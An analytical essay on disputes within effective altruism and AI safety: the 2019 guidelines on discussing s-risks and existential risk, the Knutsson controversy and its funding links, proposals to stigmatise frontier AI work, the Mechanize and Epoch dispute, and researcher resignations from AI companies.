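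The lack of co-authorship between the two fields doesn't show that anyone suppressed anything. People usually write papers with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues, who tend to share their methods, so chemists and historians rarely write together either. Roytburg and Miller think the dispute over priorities lies behind the divide, which is plausible, but a map of co-authors can't distinguish hostility from different training. It also leaves out people who read and criticise the other field's work without writing papers with its researchers.

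A low figure would not have ruled out suppression of dissent either, because the map includes only people who published. It would omit a researcher who gave up on a critical paper after a senior colleague advised against it.

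## Can rival groups agree in writing on how to treat each other's priorities?

In 2019, two groups within effective altruism that had kept almost as separate as AI safety and AI ethics tried to cooperate. Each group wrote guidelines for its own writers on treating the other's concerns more carefully.

One group, which included most of the movement's best-known organisations, wanted above all to secure a large and flourishing future. The other held a suffering-focused ethics and wanted above all to prevent s-risks. Its main organisation was the Berlin-based Effective Altruism Foundation, which did some of its research under the name Foundational Research Institute. Both groups worried about advanced AI, but they had hardly worked together before 2018, according to the foundation's review of 2019.

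### The same forecast, opposite conclusions

Suppose two people agree that the future will contain 100 units of happiness for every 10 units of suffering. The first gives happiness and suffering equal weight, gets a balance of 100 − 10 = 90, and concludes that extinction would be a terrible loss. The second counts each unit of suffering 20 times, gets 100 − 200 = −100, and concludes that this future would be worse than none.

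She might then conclude that extinction would be good. The foundation firmly opposed any attempt to cause it, but people on the other side could still fear that a reader would act on such an argument. The unilateralist's curse makes that fear more reasonable, since one reader among many thousands could do serious harm.

Simon Knutsson (2019), a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked for the Foundational Research Institute, described an earlier attempt at a compromise. He recalled that Lukas Gloor, who later helped write the foundation's guidelines, and William MacAskill had discussed whether effective altruists could all treat suffering as two or three times as important as happiness. In the example above, either weight would leave the balance well above zero, so the person who started at 20 would have made nearly the whole concession. Knutsson did not know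 whether Gloor and MacAskill had agreed on anything. People can't easily change their values by agreement, and the 2019 guidelines dealt only with what people say in public.

### What each side asked of its own writers

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, set out the foundation's requests. They thought a person was especially likely to do harm if she held three beliefs at once:

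1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. People should always do whatever seems best by their own calculation, even against common sense and the views of most others.
3. People should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

The foundation already discouraged the second belief and regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism, so it asked people to argue less for the first, that the future will be bad. The first belief is harmless in someone who rejects the second, but the foundation could not be sure that all its readers would reject the second.

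Vollmer and colleagues therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They asked anyone whose text centred on the idea of destroying the world to reconsider publishing it, and suggested that researchers could share such texts privately. They also asked writers to give context for vivid descriptions of suffering. The requests covered blogs, social media, talks, books and scholarly publications.

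Some of their reasons were moral, since violence is wrong and other people's values matter. Others concerned the foundation's own cause. An attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire, leaving more suffering than before, and make suffering-focused groups outcasts. If they wrote cooperatively, they could expect joint retreats with leading AI researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to talent and large donors.

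Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who was then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote the matching text, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). He asked writers on the larger side to acknowledge that humanity could avoid extinction and still end up with a deeply flawed future. For example, AI systems might fight one another, or a single world power might follow bad principles. He also wanted writers to disclose assumptions that the other side might reject. A writer who says that preventing extinction would save trillions of future lives should add that she is assuming those lives would be good on average and that it matters whether they exist.

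Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's text: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, CFAR, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. So did the researchers MacAskill, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman.

| | The foundation's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Writers focused on reducing suffering | Organisations and writers focused on existential risk |
| Main request | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, and avoid saying the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that a future without extinction could still go badly wrong |
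| Contested views | Include some of the best arguments against your own position, and mention how widely effective altruists accept them | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
| The other side's priority | Consider acknowledging that preventing extinction and ensuring a flourishing future also help | Mention ways to reduce astronomical harms, if you are comfortable doing so and the audience is receptive |
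| Feedback | Ask people with different views, or the foundation's staff | For foundational work, ask someone who knows the s-risk perspective |
| If cooperation conflicts with truth | Choose honesty | Choose promoting the truth |

Beckstead expanded on the last rule, saying he didn't want anyone to present an idea as more plausible than they thought it was, cite work that didn't deserve it, or support a proposal they found unpromising. Vollmer and colleagues likewise told readers they were not asking them to lie.

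But people can mislead others without lying. Suppose six out of ten suffering-focused writers think the future will be bad overall, and four of those six decide to write about something else. None of the ten has lied, but a reader who counts their articles will think only two of them hold the view. A rule against saying false things doesn't correct this, and a reader who has never heard of the guidelines has no reason to suspect it.

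Under both texts, anyone who committed or advocated clear and serious acts of violence for a good cause would also be unwelcome in effective altruism, and people who heard of such plans should report them. The rule would cover robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money away, but not lying to donors, which isn't violent. The foundation said it knew of no actual cases of such violence. The rule barely restricted anyone's research, and it addressed the danger more directly than the advice about pessimism did.

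Neither document was originally meant for the public. Each asked its readers to get permission before passing it on.

### Knutsson's objections

Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's two directors, sent both documents to Knutsson on 18 July 2019. He described them as a coordinated effort in which the foundation would promote s-risks and pessimism about the future less, while more widely read texts would take its perspective into account. The foundation had already been able to comment on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Knutsson says someone also told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines.

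He refused to endorse them, partly because he didn't think a university employee should. Torges mentioned similar reservations within Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute does not appear among the endorsers, although the foundation had named it as one of the organisations Beckstead's text was meant to reach. Within two weeks Knutsson asked the Foundational Research Institute to remove him from its website, and in October he published a long essay about this and other complaints.

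Knutsson thought that philosophers should test their ideas against one another openly, and that the public should know about any organised effort to influence which ideas they defend. His own work gave him a particular reason to object. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, often say that it would require destroying the world. Knutsson replied in "The World Destruction Argument" that classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, would similarly require killing everyone if happier beings could take our place. If he is right, a violent person could misuse either theory, but the guidelines asked only one side to avoid suggesting that its theory favours extinction.

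A journal had already accepted the paper when Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson said no, and Torges didn't press him. Jonas Vollmer, the foundation's other director, later told Knutsson about a forum post that quoted the paper. Vollmer had spoken to the post's author beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used the phrase "world destruction". Torges had also contacted a philosophy professor whose seminar defended the claim that it is not unreasonable to believe extinction would be good. Knutsson didn't know what Torges had said to the professor.

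Nobody stopped any of this work. The paper kept its title, the forum post appeared, and Torges may only have asked the professor to be careful. Colleagues often suggest new titles. But Torges worked for an organisation that gave out grants, and he was writing to someone who had just heard that following the guidelines might bring him money, which makes even a friendly suggestion harder to ignore.

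Knutsson also complained that the foundation suggested in its text citing Beckstead's doctoral thesis and several works by Beckstead's colleagues. This is weaker evidence of anything improper, because those philosophers had written some of the best-known defences of the opposing view, and a writer who wants to present that view fairly has good reason to cite them. The foundation offered the works as examples and left the choice to the writer.

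Knutsson also suspected, without direct evidence, that Beckstead and his allies might have exaggerated their fear of violence to suppress a rival ethical view. Someone can sincerely fear violence and also be glad that opponents are arguing less, and it would be very hard to find out how much each motive mattered.

Readers on the EA Forum mostly disliked the essay. In the discussion under *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one commenter called the essay petty and thought guidelines against encouraging people to end the world were very reasonable. The commenter also criticised Knutsson for not giving the people he accused a chance to reply before publication. Knutsson said he lacked time, did not expect honest answers, and feared for his safety if word spread that he was working on the essay. A second commenter objected to his publishing confidential correspondence,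 and another thought a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable.

They had a point about the research. Knutsson had mixed the guidelines with much less important complaints, such as whether Bostrom had exaggerated on his CV, and he had to correct what he wrote about a ghostwriter. But readers who dismissed the essay because of the CV did not answer his complaint about secrecy. One user pointed out that, since the essay was about silencing dissent, commenting on it would be better than just downvoting it.

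### What connects the grant to the guidelines?

In July 2019, the same month Knutsson received the guidelines, Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1,000,000 over two years. Beckstead was one of two people who investigated the grant. The grant averaged $500,000 a year, about half of the $994,000 the foundation planned to spend in 2020.

Open Philanthropy explained on its grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, that it had felt ambivalent about that foundation's earlier work. It thought that speculative ideas about suffering could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and similar grantees to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". The page doesn't mention the guidelines, but their purpose was very similar.

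The foundation was more explicit in its review of 2019, where it wrote that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines. It expected its own set to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. So the foundation itself thought the guidelines had helped or would help it get money.

That doesn't prove that the funder made the guidelines a condition of the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with one of the foundation's managers that there might have been no grant without them, but this is a second-hand impression, cautiously worded. On 31 October he asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines and whether Beckstead had influenced what the foundation wrote. Knutsson (2019) reports that a communications officer twice replied that the organisation had nothing to add to the grant page.

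Knutsson asked Torges whether Beckstead had edited the foundation's text, and whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had said that guidelines would make a grant larger or more likely. According to Knutsson (2019), Torges first replied that he couldn't share more information, and then that the foundation was not interested in discussing the matter with him. The replies are known only from Knutsson's summaries, because neither correspondent told him whether he could publish them.

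An organisation may refuse such questions because the answer is embarrassing or because it doesn't trust the person asking, so the refusals are poor evidence either way. The guidelines probably helped the foundation win the grant. It is unknown whether anyone at Open Philanthropy asked for them or chose any of their wording. But even without a formal condition, a group that relies on a funder for about half its budget can infer that it should change how it communicates if the funder says it is worried about that.

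The problem was worse because Beckstead represented one side in a philosophical disagreement while helping to decide whether the other side's main organisation should receive a large grant. He may have handled this scrupulously, but nobody outside could check, and the foundation had an obvious reason to please him.

### Were the concessions equal?

When the foundation published its review, a reader raised this question in the comments. The reader had seen the guidelines as a one-sided concession in return for grants, and was pleased to learn that Beckstead had written a set too. But the exchange still seemed uneven to the reader, because people who want a flourishing future already think a future full of suffering would be terrible, so they lose little by saying so. Suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own values and soften their arguments against the other side's.

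Someone from the foundation replied that both sets recommended discussing moral uncertainty while representing one's own views honestly. They added that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists, and that most of the people the foundation had consulted were in favour. The reader accepted some of this and thought the arrangement might be fair after all, though each side was making a different kind of concession.

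The reader also asked what the guidelines would allow. The foundation said that arguing that other problems deserve more attention than extinction seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier writing, depending on how the author framed it. A writer could not have confidently learned either answer from the guidelines, and a careful one might have avoided both subjects.

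In public debate, the suffering-focused side clearly gave up more. To match its concession, Beckstead would have had to ask his colleagues to write about practical ways to prevent extinction without arguing that the future would be good overall. He instead asked them to disclose their assumptions. That was a real concession, because it shows readers exactly where they might disagree, but his colleagues could still make their main argument as often as they liked.

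The foundation may still have made a reasonable bargain. In moral trade, people with different values each give up something minor to them that matters more to the other, and the two sacrifices need not be alike. The foundation cared more about reducing s-risks than about winning an argument about ethics, and it had already moved from public moral advocacy towards research before the guidelines existed. Vollmer and colleagues also claimed that most researchers who focus on suffering make the empirical prediction that the future will be very positive. If so, few of them would mind having to avoid pessimistic predictions.

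In return, the foundation got the attention of people who could do something about s-risks. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco with 21 AI safety and strategy researchers, including people from OpenAI and DeepMind. Torges credited Beckstead with inviting several of the attendees. If a few of them later designed AI systems less likely to fight one another, that could easily be worth more to the foundation than publishing another essay on pessimism.

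The bargain was much worse for someone like Knutsson. His work consisted of the kind of argument the foundation was giving up, and a workshop for AI researchers did not make up for writing less of it. The foundation acknowledged that it could not speak for everyone with suffering-focused views. It had the authority to make promises about its own publications but not on behalf of a philosopher at Stockholm University.

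The guidelines did not bind everyone to the same degree either. Both texts were worded as recommendations, but Knutsson understood from Torges that the foundation's set bound people it employed or funded. In 2019 its fund made six grants totalling $221,306. If Knutsson was right, those grantees also had to follow rules that the foundation's counterparts on the other side had only endorsed. An organisation may reasonably decide what its staff publish in its name, but controlling what a grantee writes on a personal blog is harder to justify.

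Readers had the least say. A student who wanted to know whether the future was worth protecting might read both sides without learning that they had coordinated what to emphasise. Publishing the guidelines would have taken hardly any effort and solved much of this problem. She could then have allowed for the missing arguments, and anyone who thought the terms were unfair could have objected before they took effect.

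One participant in the forum discussion thought it might be better to have two organisations, with the foundation concentrating on s-risks and emphasising moral uncertainty while a separate group promoted suffering-focused ethics. The foundation could then cooperate with people who want a flourishing future without having to promise that nobody would argue against their views. But the separate group would need its own money, and a funder who disliked its arguments would have little reason to provide it.

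### What became of the guidelines

The foundation published both sets of guidelines in December 2019, two months after Knutsson's essay. It said, without naming him, that some community members had suggested making them public. It also listed the guidelines among its mistakes for the year, saying that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner. By then Knutsson had lost access to the version he received in July. He suspected that the foundation had softened some of the wording after he complained, but it would not show him the earlier text.

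In 2020 the foundation and its research institute combined their work on s-risks as the Center on Long-Term Risk. Vollmer left that June. The foundation had promised to reassess its attempt at cooperation at the end of the year, and to change or even abandon the guidelines if they weren't working. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the center postponed the evaluation by a few months. It was still reporting on the guidelines in *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, two and a half years after developing them with Beckstead.

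A useful evaluation would have to look at both sides. It could count how often 80,000 Hours and the other endorsers mentioned flawed futures, or disclosed the assumptions Beckstead listed, in their publications before and after July 2019. Finding out what suffering-focused writers left unsaid would be harder. Someone would have to ask them in confidence whether they had dropped or softened anything, and that person should not be one of their funders.

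Knutsson, at least, later published a journal article about trade-offs between reducing extinction risk and reducing s-risks, which a forum user recommended under the title *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. But he had a university post when he refused to endorse the guidelines, so his example is weak evidence of what a writer who depended on the foundation for income would have felt free to publish.

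## Should people be shamed for building advanced AI?

The 2019 guidelines asked people to be considerate towards colleagues whose values they did not share. Some members of the AI safety community think this goes too far when it covers people who make AI more powerful. About four years ago, an effective altruist complained on the EA Forum about constantly meeting such people at community events. The writer said that most of the community seemed to believe this work was among the most harmful in the world, yet everyone treated it as small talk. The writer had just asked someone who sold AI about the ethics of the work, and got little more than a shrug. The writer thought that people would not be so relaxed about a lobbyist for nuclear weapons, and that they should consider ostracising people who make AI more powerful too.

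### Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has made the most detailed case for making work on advanced AI shameful, which he presented in 2023 as a prediction. He thought that people forecasting AI progress focused too much on technical difficulty and assumed that money and talented people would keep arriving. If AI took people's jobs, produced disturbing pornography or helped terrorists, he argued, the public might find the whole industry disgusting.

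Disgust spreads by association, so Miller expected it to affect everything the industry needs. Researchers who found that nobody would date them or rent them a flat could move to cybersecurity or video games, which also pay well. Investors would sell their shares. Suppliers of chips, office space and legal advice would drop AI companies to protect their reputations. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws, as they did against chemical weapons after the First World War and against human cloning in the 1990s.

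In 2023 Miller took no position on whether people should be shamed for building advanced AI, but by 2025 he was calling for it. He argued that people attach moral judgments to other people rather than to abstract risks, so nobody will believe a parent who says that a neighbour is endangering her children and then invites him to dinner. He wanted the community to denounce those who build, fund and defend the most advanced AI, including the companies' safety staff, whose work he regards as public relations. He thought that once they had felt enough shame, they should be offered a way back if they blew the whistle on their employers and joined the opposition.

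Miller's historical examples show that stigma can help bring about a law, but no one expected mustard gas or cloning to be as profitable as AI. He also mentions that researchers on intelligence and sex differences have faced moral condemnation for decades, and that those who remain are unusually stubborn and thick-skinned. He thinks AI researchers would give up more easily because they are used to being admired. But if he is only partly right, stigma would leave AI to be built by the people who care least about what others think.

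Events have so far supported half of Miller's prediction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a growing American backlash over jobs and electricity bills that has made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. But investors have not stopped funding AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will have to describe their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, before they sell shares to the public. They would be unlikely to prepare for a public sale if investors were shunning them. Miller's prediction runs to 2043, though, so the backlash has plenty of time to grow.

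### Who counts as responsible?

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, also wants people who develop frontier AI to face stigma, but he objects to extending it from those responsible for the work to everyone associated with it. An engineer who builds self-driving cars works on AI, and so in a sense does someone trying to stop it, but neither is building a system that might take over the world. Habryka thinks the public will never aim its disapproval perfectly, but that campaigners can help it aim better. Miller largely agreed, and said he did not object to people making domain-specific systems.

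The effect of stigma depends on which jobs it targets. Suppose a researcher values making frontier models more capable at 10, a safety job at the same company at 8, and leaving AI at 6. Stigma lowers the value of a job by 3.

| Job | No stigma | Stigma on everyone at the company | Stigma on capability work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Safety at the same company | 8 | 5 | 8 |
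| Outside AI | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the stigma falls on everyone, the researcher keeps making models more capable, because staying is still worth 7 to her and leaving is worth 6. A colleague who would only do safety work leaves, because staying is worth only 5 to her. If the stigma falls only on capability work, the colleague stays and the researcher switches to safety work too. The numbers are invented, but whenever safety jobs are less attractive to begin with, a broad stigma will tend to drive people out of those jobs first.

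A community can't know whom to shun for building advanced AI unless it can tell capability work from safety work. People can't agree on where capability work ends, because so much safety research also makes AI more capable. One person who had argued against ostracism in the EA Forum discussion was asked about it four years later. They said the advocate of ostracism had been much closer to the truth, but that both of them should first have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between making AI safe and making it capable.

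One LessWrong user thought it was fine to tell a researcher that her work was evil, but usually wrong to call her evil, because that closes off conversation and makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Another worried that if people help to make someone an outcast and then discover they were mistaken, an apology won't undo much of the damage.

Miller was not persuaded. Safety experts had been talking politely to AI developers for a decade, he said, and well-meaning people had joined the companies to make them more careful, but capabilities were still improving faster than safety. He thought critics should polarise the debate now, while they still had some influence. His complaint about persuasion is fair, but it does not show that shame would work.

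### What ostracism might cost

Shame works best on people who care about the opinion of whoever is shaming them. At an AI company, those are mostly the people who already worry about safety, read the AI safety community's forums and have friends in it. If they resign, their employer may replace them with people who worry less. If they stay but stop talking to their critics, people outside lose a source of information and a chance to influence the company. The AI safety community is also much smaller than the industry, so it might isolate only itself.

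The discussion of Miller's proposal gives a small example of ties breaking. Participants debated whether Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps, was evil or merely a careerist. One remarked that careerism without moral reflection described many employees of frontier AI companies perfectly. A researcher who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. They said it gave them no wish to deal with the people who made it, whether or not those people boycotted them. The researcher took AI risk seriously and chose to talk to critics, so the campaign would have lost the kind of insider it most needed.

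Another participant replied that if his own estimates of the risk were even roughly right, people at these companies were committing the greatest atrocity in history. He said he could not be expected to hide that conclusion just because it was insulting. He still respected employees who understood that their mistakes could do unprecedented harm, but he complained that the OpenAI researcher did not seem to treat the job that way.

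Status within a small group can also change behaviour. The effective altruist who wanted ostracism had become vegan partly because people they admired cared about animals, even though most of the world eats meat. Disapproval probably affects people most when they are choosing a first job, because they have no salary to give up yet. That disapproval would have had to compete with encouragement from the same community, since the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was advertising jobs at OpenAI.

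One defence of taking such jobs is that a researcher can learn what she needs there for safety work later. Nobody in the discussion knew how many people made the switch. The advocate of ostracism suggested asking for commitments in advance. This person ran a cryptocurrency investment group whose members promised to give away everything they earned above $2 million after tax, and did not expect others to trust their good intentions without such a promise. A researcher joining an AI company could similarly tell her friends which safety job she hopes to move to and by what date, which would give them a better basis for judging her than where she works.

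### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025, a group of colleagues faced all these questions at once in a case involving Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies and forecasts AI progress. Its biggest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and many people in the AI safety community considered it one of their own.

On 17 April three people from Epoch announced a company called Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, said they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems could learn to do entire jobs, with the goal of automating the whole economy. They pointed out that the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year, and predicted vast abundance, which they wanted to bring about as soon as possible. Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, and he and Ege Erdil planned to stay there for another month or so. Matthew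 Barnett had already left.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, responded to the announcement by telling Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor," as Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025). Another user took the announcement as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier AI. A director at Epoch joked about getting "a comms crisis" as a birthday present, according to Arab Times.

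In his defense, Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that he still considered himself an effective altruist, but that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value for much of the movement. He said a prominent member had called him a "sellout and traitor" just for co-founding an AI company. One critic replied that the betrayal was taking money from people who wanted to slow AI down and using the results to speed it up, not founding the company. After others objected, the critic accepted a more accurate description, that the funders had wanted to understand where AI was heading without accidentally advancing it.

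Barnett denied the charge. He said he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI, that Mechanize was a new company with separate investors, and that it did not plan to "meaningfully" use tools or data from his earlier jobs. He also thought it absurd that anyone should have to share the opinions of an old employer's funders forever. Chris Leong, another forum user, replied that the word "meaningfully" left him unsure what Barnett had denied, though he was not accusing Barnett of being vague on purpose. Barnett thought it unfair to keep treating an accusation as credible when nobody had given evidence for it.

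The claim that Barnett had hidden his views is easier to check. Another user pointed out that he had spent at least two and a half years arguing publicly and at length against slowing AI down. The critic eventually concluded that Besiroglu had behaved badly, because he had helped found Epoch and shape what others expected of it. The critic was not sure that Barnett had behaved badly.

Leong's main objection was that the founders had damaged trust for everybody, whether or not anyone had lied. A forecasting group needs people with different opinions, or its forecasts will only repeat what its members already believe, and it needs outsiders to share information freely. Both depend on trust that the less worried members will not use what they learn to profit from faster AI. He thought funders would now be warier of groups with varied opinions. He wanted organisations to think harder about whom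 they were empowering, although he would still hire someone with opposite views who was honest, wise and responsible.

A reader asked how Epoch could follow this advice. If it hired only people who expected AI to be dangerous and to arrive soon, its forecasts would predictably agree with them. If it hired sceptics and made them promise never to start an AI company, few would apply, and the promise might not be legal. Leong preferred rules about conflicts of interest that left people free to hold any view. But sceptics would find such rules much more restrictive than believers, since only sceptics might want to start an AI company.

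Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the founders' right to act on their own judgment and thought Elmore's remark was unreasonable. As far as he could tell, the founders had gained only skills and reputation from Epoch's funders, who had got research in return. He considered this a fair trade between people with partly different values. He argued that AI is so complicated that one reasonable person can think a project is excellent while another thinks it is harmful. He had no objection to Barnett calling himself an effective altruist if Barnett sincerely believed in Mechanize. Marcus Abramovitch, who had invested in Mechanize, mostly agreed with Nanda.

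Epoch AI responded in June with *What is Epoch?* (2025), which said that its staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organisation was neutral. Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize, and another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had earlier left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch regarded both departures as natural. It said it might negotiate a fair price with employees who wanted to make money from work they had done there. It did not mention any such deal with Mechanize, so Leong's question about the word "meaningfully" still has no public answer.

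His prediction about money has fared worse. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $21.8 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and April 2025, and another $26.1 million in 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million in October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made two smaller grants the same year. So the dispute did not stop Epoch's main funder from giving. It may still have made grants harder to get for younger groups without Epoch's record, and the list doesn't show whether funders attached new conditions.

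### Three different charges

People called the founders traitors for several reasons that need different evidence and justify different responses.

| Charge | What a critic would have to show | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The terms on which someone accepted money, data or confidences, and how they broke those terms | Repayment, payment for using the work, loss of access to confidential information |
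| Harmful project | That the project makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely than it would otherwise be | Refusing to fund, supply, advise or work for it; public criticism; regulation |
| Wrong opinion | That the opinion is false | Argument, and at most not hiring the person for a job that depends on that opinion |

Breaking a promise is wrong whichever side someone is on, so a charge of betrayal shouldn't depend on whether the accuser likes what the person did next. Like Mechanize's founders, Hobbhahn took skills and a reputation from Epoch and used them to start an organisation with a definite view of AI, Apollo. Few people in the AI safety community would call him a traitor. If they judge the two cases differently only because they like Apollo and dislike Mechanize, their actual objection is that Mechanize is harmful.

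A promise can also lapse without anyone acting dishonestly. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he had started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. One forum user asked whether an organisation that changes its mind should offer to return unspent donations. For example, a progressive campaign group that turned moderate should not use progressives' donations to promote its new position. But Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts, and they may have received them.

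When OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI systems, Epoch disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked about it. This was a real failure of openness, and Epoch has admitted the mistake and promised to tell all contributors in future. That remedy addresses the failure, and people could agree on it without first settling whether AI is dangerous.

The charge of harm depends on how much difference Mechanize could make. One forum user thought the difference was negligible, because founders often announce wildly ambitious AI companies and most of them fail. Abramovitch said he was much more worried about companies trying to build superhuman researchers than about useful automation of ordinary work. That defence weakened when Mechanize turned to automating software engineering, since AI companies could use the results to build better AI. The founders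 also expected human-level AI to arrive later than most people in the community did, and one of them thought it would take another 30 to 40 years. If it arrives sooner, they will have less time than they expect to correct a mistake.

Sevilla said publicly that he favoured faster AI partly because his older relatives might not live to benefit from it if progress were slower. He would not accept a delay of 100 years even if it cut the chance that AI turns out badly from 15 to 1 per cent. Some readers called this selfish. Others replied that caring most about people alive today is a common view, and that he might have been criticised less if he had not mentioned his family. Someone who thinks he is wrong can say why, or decline to fund work that depends on his judgment. Shaming him for explaining his motives would mostly discourage other directors from explaining theirs.

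The public evidence supports a serious argument about harm, but does not support calling Barnett a traitor. A critic who believes that Mechanize endangers everyone has good reason to refuse to work there and to urge others to do the same. The critic would need to name a promise that Barnett broke to accuse him of betrayal.

### Safety jobs at AI companies

Someone who joins a frontier AI company to make it safer is harder to judge. Miller would shame her along with her colleagues, while Habryka's distinction leaves open whether she is responsible for what the company builds.

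Some safety work is very hard to do outside AI companies, because studying what happens inside the most advanced models requires access to them and a great deal of computing power. Defenders of working at these companies also credit safety-minded staff with setting up the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and hope such staff would help rival companies coordinate in a crisis. They argue that if a safety-minded researcher turns down a job, someone less careful will take it.

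That last argument is weaker than it sounds. If the company could easily find someone just as capable, her joining does little harm, but also little good. She makes a large difference only if she would do something her replacement would not, such as refuse to approve a dangerous model. Her salary, shares and friendships will make refusing harder the longer she stays. The company can also point to her research to reassure politicians, even if nobody acts on it.

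A cybersecurity specialist at a software company argued in 2026 that people frame the choice too narrowly. Many problems can arise only after someone connects a model to real data and gives it permission to act, so banks, hospitals and software firms need safety staff too. Companies in other industries have long managed the risks of products they didn't make. An airline has to manage the safety of aircraft that Boeing built, and since 2011 American regulators have expected banks to check the financial models they use, whoever made them. The specialist concedes that research on the inner workings of models belongs mostly at the frontier companies.

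This is good advice for someone who wants to prevent harm from today's systems. It is less helpful to someone who fears that a company will lose control of a model during training, before any bank or hospital has it. The specialist gives more weight than most of the AI safety community to harms that are already happening, and also earns a living from the kind of work the essay recommends. But a researcher who thinks she must either work at a frontier company or give up on safety should at least know that she has other options.

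### Leaving in protest

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its better reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic, he thought, did understand, but believed they had to win because nobody else would be responsible.

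When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he gave up his shares two months before any of them would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He kept his shares in OpenAI, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness is unlikely to make them more valuable. A warning is more believable when it costs the speaker money, and a campaign to shame him could not have given his warning that credibility.

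Coxon objected that the whole project of building advanced AI was too dangerous; he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he says he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to win would make it cut corners. His resignation is therefore a reason to examine the race between the companies rather than evidence of misconduct by his colleagues.

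One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, agreed with him and stayed. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. So a senior employee can say alarming things without resigning, though a junior one may feel less free to do so. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to the press.

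What a company loses depends on who leaves. Coxon did pretraining research, the first and largest stage of making a model more capable, so Anthropic's safety teams lost nobody when he left. Earlier in 2026 the company had lost Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* describes his resignation letter as cryptic and vague, though he wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions. For people who fear that shame will drive out careful employees, losing someone like Sharma is more worrying than losing someone like Coxon. But neither man said he left because outsiders had shamed him, so their resignations are poor evidence that stigma works.

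Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, but Forlini (2026) complained that he had left people frightened without telling them what to do. He did have suggestions for the companies, including agreements on how fast to proceed and perhaps a temporary ban on improving their models, but these were of little use to an ordinary reader. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people, and thinks this one differed mainly in its reach and political timing. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown later that month, but nobody outside the company knows whether the resignation had anything to do with it.

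Coxon ended with a question for the researchers who remained, rather than simply telling them to quit. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports that he asked whether they should keep their heads down because AI was coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. A company can replace one researcher fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble replacing a hundred who refused to start a training run until it met conditions they had agreed on together.

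## Must everyone back the same public demand?

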